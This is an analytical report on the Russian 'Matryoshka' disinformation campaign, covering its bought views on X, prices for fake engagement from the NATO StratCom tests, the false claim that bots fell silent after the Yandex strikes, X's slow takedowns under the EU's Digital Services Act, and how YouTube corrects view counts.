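An article can be worth publishing for reasons the formula leaves out. Voters may want to know that a foreign operation is trying to influence them, even if it is doing so badly. For this reason, CheckFirst advises journalists to avoid reporting isolated fakes and always explain the wider campaign. Readers who learn how Matryoshka borrows logos and clones voices can apply that to the next clip, which they couldn't do if they learned only that Billie Eilish did not take $120 million from the Democrats.

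Newsrooms can also limit how many views their articles add to a fake. The Insider did so by withholding its links to the midterm posts. If 100,000 people had read an article with live links and 2 percent had clicked while logged in to X, they would have added about 2,000 real views to posts that may have had only a few thousand. CheckFirst and Reset Tech instead linked to archived copies of the fakes and offered their archive on request, so readers could check the evidence without adding to a post's view count. They also advised newsrooms to keep and share suspicious emails so that organisations don't repeat each other's work.

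A report that called every clip a fake would still make the campaign look far bigger than it was if it gave the view count but left out the low engagement, which MS NOW included.

### Results for a sponsor

A contractor that makes propaganda has to persuade its client that the work is worth paying for. The client can't easily find out whether a video changed anyone's mind, or even how many real people saw it. The view count is public, usually large and easy to put in a report. The four posts from September 10 had roughly 200,000 views between them. If each had 40 interactions, the operators would probably report the 200,000 views rather than the 160 interactions.

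A longer campaign can produce a more impressive total. ISD found 269 posts about the German elections. At an assumed average of 50,000 views each, they would total more than 13 million views. An official could take that as a success without asking how many of the views came from Germans, or from real people at all.

No public document shows Matryoshka's operators reporting views to anyone, so this explanation depends on an analogy with another Russian operation. The Social Design Agency is one of two Russian companies that the US Treasury sanctioned in March 2024 over Doppelgänger, a campaign that used fake copies of news websites. According to the public radio station WYSU (2024), the Treasury said the companies had acted "at the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration". If so, the agency had a government client that presumably expected some account of results.

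Besides the likely similarities already mentioned, Matryoshka and Doppelgänger are both at least partially Kremlin-funded, according to Recorded Future (2025). Smirnova's remark to DW that private companies typically do this kind of work also gives the comparison some support. But while internal files have leaked from the Social Design Agency, none are known from Matryoshka, which may have a different client, a different contract or no contractor at all. Even a close match between the two operations would not show that Matryoshka's operators report views, since a firm can count the posts it makes without faking the number of people who see them.

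A more basic problem is that the sponsor may not be fooled. Anyone who commissions bot networks presumably knows that views are for sale, and may have ordered the inflation as part of the service. A sceptical client could open a post and see that it had no comments, or ask for the audience figures that X gives to account owners. Operators trying to deceive such a client could have added more likes and replies to make the views plausible. They did not, which suggests either that nobody in Moscow checks the figures or that the views serve some other purpose.

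Nobody in the chain may want to check the counts, either. An official who receives a report with 13 million views may need a large number to show a superior as much as the contractor did. The views could then keep the funding going even if they wouldn't deceive anyone who thought about them for long. This is speculation, and confirming it would require a contract, an invoice or an internal report.

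Press coverage might be better evidence of success to show a sponsor than view counts, because it comes from independent organisations and the sponsor can verify it with a search engine. Recorded Future, which has no interest in flattering the operators, used the number of articles as its evidence of moderate success. A contractor could cite Recorded Future to make the same argument.

### When the bots seemed to fall silent

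Inflated numbers could also make Russian bots look more powerful than they are. People who believe that bots are everywhere may think Russia is behind opinions their neighbours really hold, and may stop trusting what strangers write online. An operation with hardly any real viewers could benefit from that belief without persuading anyone of a particular story.

An episode in October 2026 shows how ready people are to believe it. Between October 7 and 11, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers of Yandex, the company that runs Russia's main search engine. Within a day of the last strike, posts on X were claiming that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Alternative for Germany (AfD), Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK, as well as among critics of Anthony Fauci, the former US government scientist. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*,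 an analysis by Graphika, a company that maps online communities, found that the six most widely shared posts had a total of 6.3 million views. View counts don't show how many people saw the posts, but the average was more than a million per post, several times as many as any Matryoshka midterm clip is known to have had.

The main evidence was a genuine chart from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company. It showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 percent of its recent peak on October 11. Most of that traffic comes from Yandex's crawler, the software that visits web pages so that the search engine can index them, and the crawler stopped when the data centers failed. The chart did not count social media accounts. One version, which had 674,000 views, placed Reform UK's logo next to the chart and claimed that the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contained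 no data about the party.

DiResta names Zelensky as one of the politicians who boosted the story. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers* that Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted another chart, in which activity around the AfD fell by 30 percent and then by 56 percent. He wrote that this would be telling if confirmed. The next day the French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim, writing in its headline that pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity had collapsed.

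Graphika checked this against its own data. On Sunday, October 11, it counted 40,365 posts from 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities, down 4 percent from 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. The Sunday total had moved by as much as 38 percent in the previous eleven weeks. A fall of 56 percent would have left about 18,500 posts. None of the communities named in the claims had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces, where one would expect an outage at a Russian technology company to matter most.

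Other checks led to the same conclusion. On October 12, *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (America 2.0, 2026), an online tracker of the claim, rated its credibility as low because no platform, researcher or count of posts had shown a drop. Two days later, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (Vivdych, 2026) reported a direct measurement by LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation. LetsData found that the Russia-linked networks it follows had kept their usual weekly rhythm after the strikes. *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* (Holnburger, 2026), an analysis for the German research centre CeMAS, also called the viral charts misleading, but did not rule out that the attack could still affect Russian operations.

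People were persuaded largely by the impression, which DiResta noted, that social media had become more pleasant, rather than by data. Experts quoted in *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'* (Combs, 2026) said that people had begun to "see what they wanted to see". This is understandable, because it is comforting for someone who dislikes the AfD or Trump to think that much of their support comes from machines in Russia and could disappear overnight.

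The episode is good evidence that many people, including heads of government, already believed that Russian bots made up a noticeable part of Western political argument. It shows much less about where they got that belief, since Russian interference has been in the news since 2016 and nothing links the October story to Matryoshka's clips or their view counts. The people who spread the story relied on a chart of web traffic and their own impressions.

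It also does not show that Matryoshka's operators want a reputation for power. They might, since a population that suspects bots everywhere is easier to divide. But such a reputation also has disadvantages for Russia, because a government that thinks bots can decide elections has more reason to impose sanctions, press X to remove accounts or, as Lithuania's prime minister did, call for more attacks on Russian data centers. The viral story did not make the bots look especially strong either, because it implied that a few drones could switch them off.

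## What the inflation cost and how X responded

Matryoshka probably paid little for its fake views. At late-2025 market prices, 200,000 views on X cost about €13. The inflation also made the posts easier for researchers to recognise, but that hurts an operation only if the platform acts on it. In August 2026, X took six days to remove a batch of Matryoshka videos that researchers had publicly identified within one day.

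### What 200,000 views cost

Anyone can buy likes, followers or views from websites that sell them, usually for cryptocurrency. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, has tested this market six times since 2019. In the latest test, from September to November 2025, its researchers set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and bought engagement for them from ten sellers. For €252, they received about 17,600 comments, 37,800 likes, 16,000 shares and 27,700 views. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that had delivered this engagement.

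X was the most expensive of the seven platforms for a standard mix of likes, comments, views and followers, but views on their own were cheap. Their price on X had fallen since the previous year, and €10 bought 156,000. The operators may have bought more views than likes because views were cheaper, which would help explain why the German-election post had 110,200 views but only 405 likes.

At that price, 200,000 views, roughly the combined total for the four midterm posts of September 10, would cost €12.82. Views for the 269 posts about Germany, at the assumed average of 50,000 each, would cost about €860. These figures are illustrative because Matryoshka's actual costs are unknown. The operators may run their own bots, get a bulk discount or pay extra for speed.

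The price could depend heavily on speed. The sellers in the NATO test delivered an average of 76.5 percent of an order within 72 hours, down from about 96 percent in 2024, with X in the middle of the range. One Matryoshka post gained more than 100,000 views in a few minutes. The average also includes comments and followers, which may arrive more slowly than views. But the researchers received fewer than 28,000 views across all seven platforms, so the price for 156,000 views is calculated from a rate, not taken from an order of that size. A supplier who can deliver 200,000 views within an hour might charge much more. Even at ten times the price, the views on one post would cost less than €130.

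For about the same money, the operators could have tried to reach real people through advertising. The NATO researchers also spent €130 on advertisements from fake accounts on five platforms, including X, and got 206,234 views and 200 likes. These views came through the platforms' own advertising systems, so much of the audience was presumably human. The test advertisements were not political, and X might have rejected an advertisement that attacked Senate candidates under CNN's logo. Still, if the operators chose bots over advertising, price was probably not the main reason.

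Staff are probably the largest expense. According to NATO StratCom COE, €10 pays for hundreds of AI-generated videos, but people still have to choose the footage, write the script, follow the news and manage the accounts. No public document shows how many people do this work for Matryoshka or what they earn.

Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could reliably trace only four of the experiment's ten cryptocurrency payments. One led to a seller apparently based in Russia, whose address had received about $265,000 in 681 payments between September 2023 and October 2025. The seller's business was very heavy in 2024 and fell sharply after that year's elections. That would fit a seller with political customers, but nothing connects the address to Matryoshka.

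### How a surge exposes a network

A post whose view count jumps to six figures and then stops rising, with no replies, is an obvious place for researchers to start. They can use its likes and reposts to connect it to other posts. If the same accounts repost two videos within the same minute, the videos probably share an operator or a supplier of fake engagement, and researchers can look for other posts that those accounts promoted. Nazari and Smirnova report that data from X's API is enough to track parts of the operation, which suggests that X could spot newly activated accounts too.

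The NATO researchers worked this way with the bots that had delivered their order. On X, those bots had also reposted attacks on the Biden administration, the Democratic Party and EU rules for online platforms, and praise for China's military, so a single bot network can evidently serve many customers. Most of what commercial bots promoted across the platforms, though, was cryptocurrency scams and advertising.

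The NATO advertisements confirm that a low rate of likes is, by itself, weak evidence of inflated views. They drew one like for every 1,031 views, a lower rate than the German-election post's, although many of their viewers were presumably human.

Exposure does the operators little harm, because they often abandon an account after one use and a new one is cheap. In the NATO survey of three markets, a fake X account cost about 1.3 euro cents on average. The operation has kept using the distinctive habits that researchers have tracked since 2024. Exposure would do serious harm only if X used those habits to block each new batch before it spread.

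### What X did in 2026

The response with the clearest dates concerns Sweden, which was less than a month from its parliamentary election. Nazari and Smirnova, whose organisations are Alliance4Europe and CeMAS, recorded what happened:

- **August 18:** Matryoshka published at least six videos on X. Antibot4Navalny and Sweden's public broadcaster reported on them the next day.
- **August 22:** The videos were still online. That evening, the two organisations reported them to X as illegal impersonation, using the reporting tool that EU law requires.
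- **August 23:** X refused to remove them, answering that they were not subject to removal under the heading "Scams and fraud in Sweden".
- **August 24:** X removed the videos.

It is unclear why X changed course. The organisations had also alerted the European Commission, Sweden's platform regulator, electoral authorities, the targeted parties and the news outlets whose names the videos used, so any of them could have made the decisive complaint. Or X's staff may have reconsidered without outside pressure.

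Nazari and Smirnova conclude that X has acted against Matryoshka's content only after researchers had flagged it and it had spread. Their evidence supports this for the posts they followed, but if X had removed other posts within minutes, outside researchers might never have seen them and so could not have counted them as successes.

Six days was far too slow to make much difference to the audience for the Swedish videos, because attention on X fades quickly. Removing a video on the sixth day can stop people from finding it later through a search or a link, but most people who would ever see it in their feeds probably already have.

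X made a public statement about the midterms on October 14, about a month after the first celebrity clips. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company had suspended 13,000 accounts linked to Iran, China and Russia but gave no figure for each country. *X suspende 13 mil cuentas vinculadas a Irán, Rusia y China* (Periódico Zócalo, 2026) describes three suspected operations. X credited its "proactive sweeps and investigations" and said the accounts had targeted politicians across the political spectrum.

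The statement, as Sunil quotes it, does not mention Matryoshka, the celebrity clips or view counts. Some of the 13,000 accounts may have belonged to the operation, but the description is too general to tell. Their loss may also have been less damaging than it sounds, because 13,000 replacements at 1.3 cents each would cost about €170, though older accounts with a convincing history would presumably cost more.

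X can find fake accounts without outside help. In August 2026 it announced that its safety team had uncovered 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, according to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026). About 200 of them had posted in ways that could manipulate the American debate over AI and energy. Before the 2024 election, by contrast, X suspended accounts that the US government and researchers had already identified as part of a Russian operation, according to WWNO's *X takes down accounts associated with Russian influence operation group* (2024). X also suspended the account behind the Talarico videos by late the day after they appeared, so it can evidently act faster than it did in the Swedish case.

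### Whether X corrected the counts

No published account describes X lowering the view count on a Matryoshka post. On October 23, Meduza described counts that stop moving, which leaves the fake views on display. When X deletes a post, the count disappears too, but this doesn't correct it for people who already saw the inflated number.

In the NATO study, X had removed 82 percent of the identified fake accounts after five weeks. About 57 percent of the fake engagement on X was gone after four weeks, compared with 38 percent in the 2024 round and 26 percent in 2020. In the study's summary, this is rounded differently, to about half of the identified fake accounts and interactions. By either set of figures, X did better than most of the other platforms.

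But NATO StratCom COE gives no separate removal rate for views, which may stay in the total after X deletes the accounts behind them. Similarly, the study found that fake engagement on VKontakte, a Russian social network, remained after the platform removed 96 percent of the accounts behind it. X's 57 percent removal rate therefore does not show that any view count fell.

Even if X had removed fake views at that rate, the cost to Matryoshka would have been small. To have 200,000 views left after four weeks, an operator would need to order about 461,000, for roughly €30, and Matryoshka hardly needs the view count to last that long.

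User reports made little difference in the test. The researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts after five weeks, and X removed 2.5 percent of them within five days. The reported accounts had presumably already escaped X's own checks, so they may have been unusually hard to recognise. The low figure still fits the Swedish case, in which X at first rejected a detailed report.

### What the law requires of X

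The strictest rules of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) have applied to X since August 2023, because X counts as a very large platform. Article 16 requires X to let people report illegal content and to handle their reports in a timely, careful and objective way, but sets no fixed deadline. Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess risks to elections in the EU at least once a year, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation, and to take reasonable and effective measures against them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

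The DSA does not make false statements illegal or set a standard of accuracy for view counts, so a report under Article 16 has to rely on another law. In the Swedish case, Nazari and Smirnova point to Sweden's trademark law, because the videos used the logos of real news organisations. They also point to a provision of the Swedish criminal code, because some of the videos contained damaging false claims about identifiable people.

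The duty to reduce risks fits inflated views better, because it covers a whole network's behaviour and does not depend on whether each video is illegal. Nazari and Smirnova call X's slow response a potential failure to meet that duty. One late removal might not prove a breach, but the operation's return at one European election after another makes a stronger case. The Commission would decide whether X had breached the duty.

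In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA. It found, among other things, that the paid blue checkmark deceived users about whether X had verified an account. A view counter full of bot traffic could also mislead users about a post, but X designed and sold the checkmark, while outsiders faked the views, so the precedent is suggestive at most. A similar ruling on view counts would not directly help American voters either, because the DSA's risk rules concern effects within the EU.

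US federal law does not require X to remove foreign propaganda or correct a view count. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post and for removing posts in good faith. The First Amendment limits the government's power to order a platform to take down political speech. Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money on American elections, but the ban applies mainly to the people who spend it.

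In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, banned knowingly selling or buying fake signs of social media influence, such as followers or views from bots, when they are used to misrepresent someone's importance for a commercial purpose. A seller of views might break this rule, but a political operation probably falls outside it. The rule doesn't require X to find fake views or subtract them from its counts.

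### How YouTube removes fake views

YouTube has long revised view counts after the fact. In December 2012 it deleted 2 billion views from the channels of record companies including Universal and Sony, according to Castaldo and colleagues. In their data on French news and politics channels from 2021 and 2022, YouTube removed about 22.5 million views, only 0.5 percent of the total. But a fifth of the videos accounted for more than 80 percent of the removals, and the most heavily corrected channels lost the equivalent of 40 percent of their real views.

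YouTube does not publish its corrections, so the researchers inferred them. They recorded each video's view count every hour and looked for drops. A correction stays hidden if a video gains more views in an hour than YouTube removes, so they used a machine learning model to estimate these hidden corrections. The same method would show whether the view counts on Matryoshka's posts ever fall.

YouTube made most of its corrections between four and six in the afternoon, which suggests it ran one large clean-up a day. More than half came after the video had stopped getting real views, whereas most videos in YouTube's trending section were less than a day old.

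That data is more than four years old. In the NATO test of late 2025, YouTube removed about 44 percent of fake engagement within four weeks, up from 21 percent in the 2024 round and 3 percent in 2020. The 2025 result again combines views with likes and other activity, and it does not show how soon YouTube made the corrections.

If X corrected view counts once a day, most real viewers would see the inflated number. A post would wait twelve hours for a correction on average, assuming posts are equally likely to appear at any hour. On the curve fitted to the Munich data, a typical post collects about 20 percent of its first day's views within ten minutes, 45 percent within an hour and 88 percent within twelve hours. X would have to detect the bots almost as quickly as they arrived to keep the inflated number from most real viewers.

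### Whether correcting or hiding the counts would work

A late correction to a view count could still help journalists judge a clip's reach, since an editor who checks the next day would see the lower number. It would do less to stop contractors from impressing sponsors with inflated counts, because a contractor can screenshot 200,000 views within the first hour.

Removing fake views also carries risks. Many video makers have complained about YouTube's sudden cuts to view counts, and any automatic system will sometimes remove real views. If X also punished posts for having fake views, anyone could spend €13 on bots to get an opponent's post suppressed. Castaldo and colleagues note that suspicious activity around a video does not necessarily come from its owner. X would do better to subtract the fake views and penalise the author only if it had other evidence against them.

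Fast corrections would also help view sellers. A seller could try several kinds of bot, see which views X removed and keep using the bots whose views remained. Removing views in batches reveals less about which bots X detects, but leaves the false count up longer.

If X hid view counts, it would no longer need to detect fake views. Operators would then have to fake likes and reposts, which cost more on X and leave accounts that researchers can examine. But the public would lose a rough guide to how widely real posts spread, and researchers would lose one of their best warning signs. ISD could document the surge in views on a German-election post only because X displayed the count.

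X could instead delay the count until it had checked the early traffic. YouTube did something similar until 2015, often freezing its counters at around 301 views while it verified the rest. On X, a one-day delay would cover most of a post's active life. Researchers could still study the surge if X gave them the hourly figures afterwards.

Castaldo and colleagues want platforms to disclose how many fake views they have removed. X could show that number next to the corrected count. If a clip were marked "1,000 views, 199,000 removed," the fake views its operators had bought would become a warning to readers. The label would work only if X found the bots in time, and it could embarrass someone whose enemies had bought the views.

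Against Matryoshka, removing posts quickly would probably achieve more than any change to the view counter. According to Nazari and Smirnova, Bluesky began removing the campaign's posts quickly after researchers alerted it. Bluesky is not especially good at dealing with fake engagement in general, and in the NATO test, all the engagement the researchers had bought there was still in place four weeks later. Bluesky limited Matryoshka by recognising the operation and taking down its posts, which X could do without first working out which views were real.
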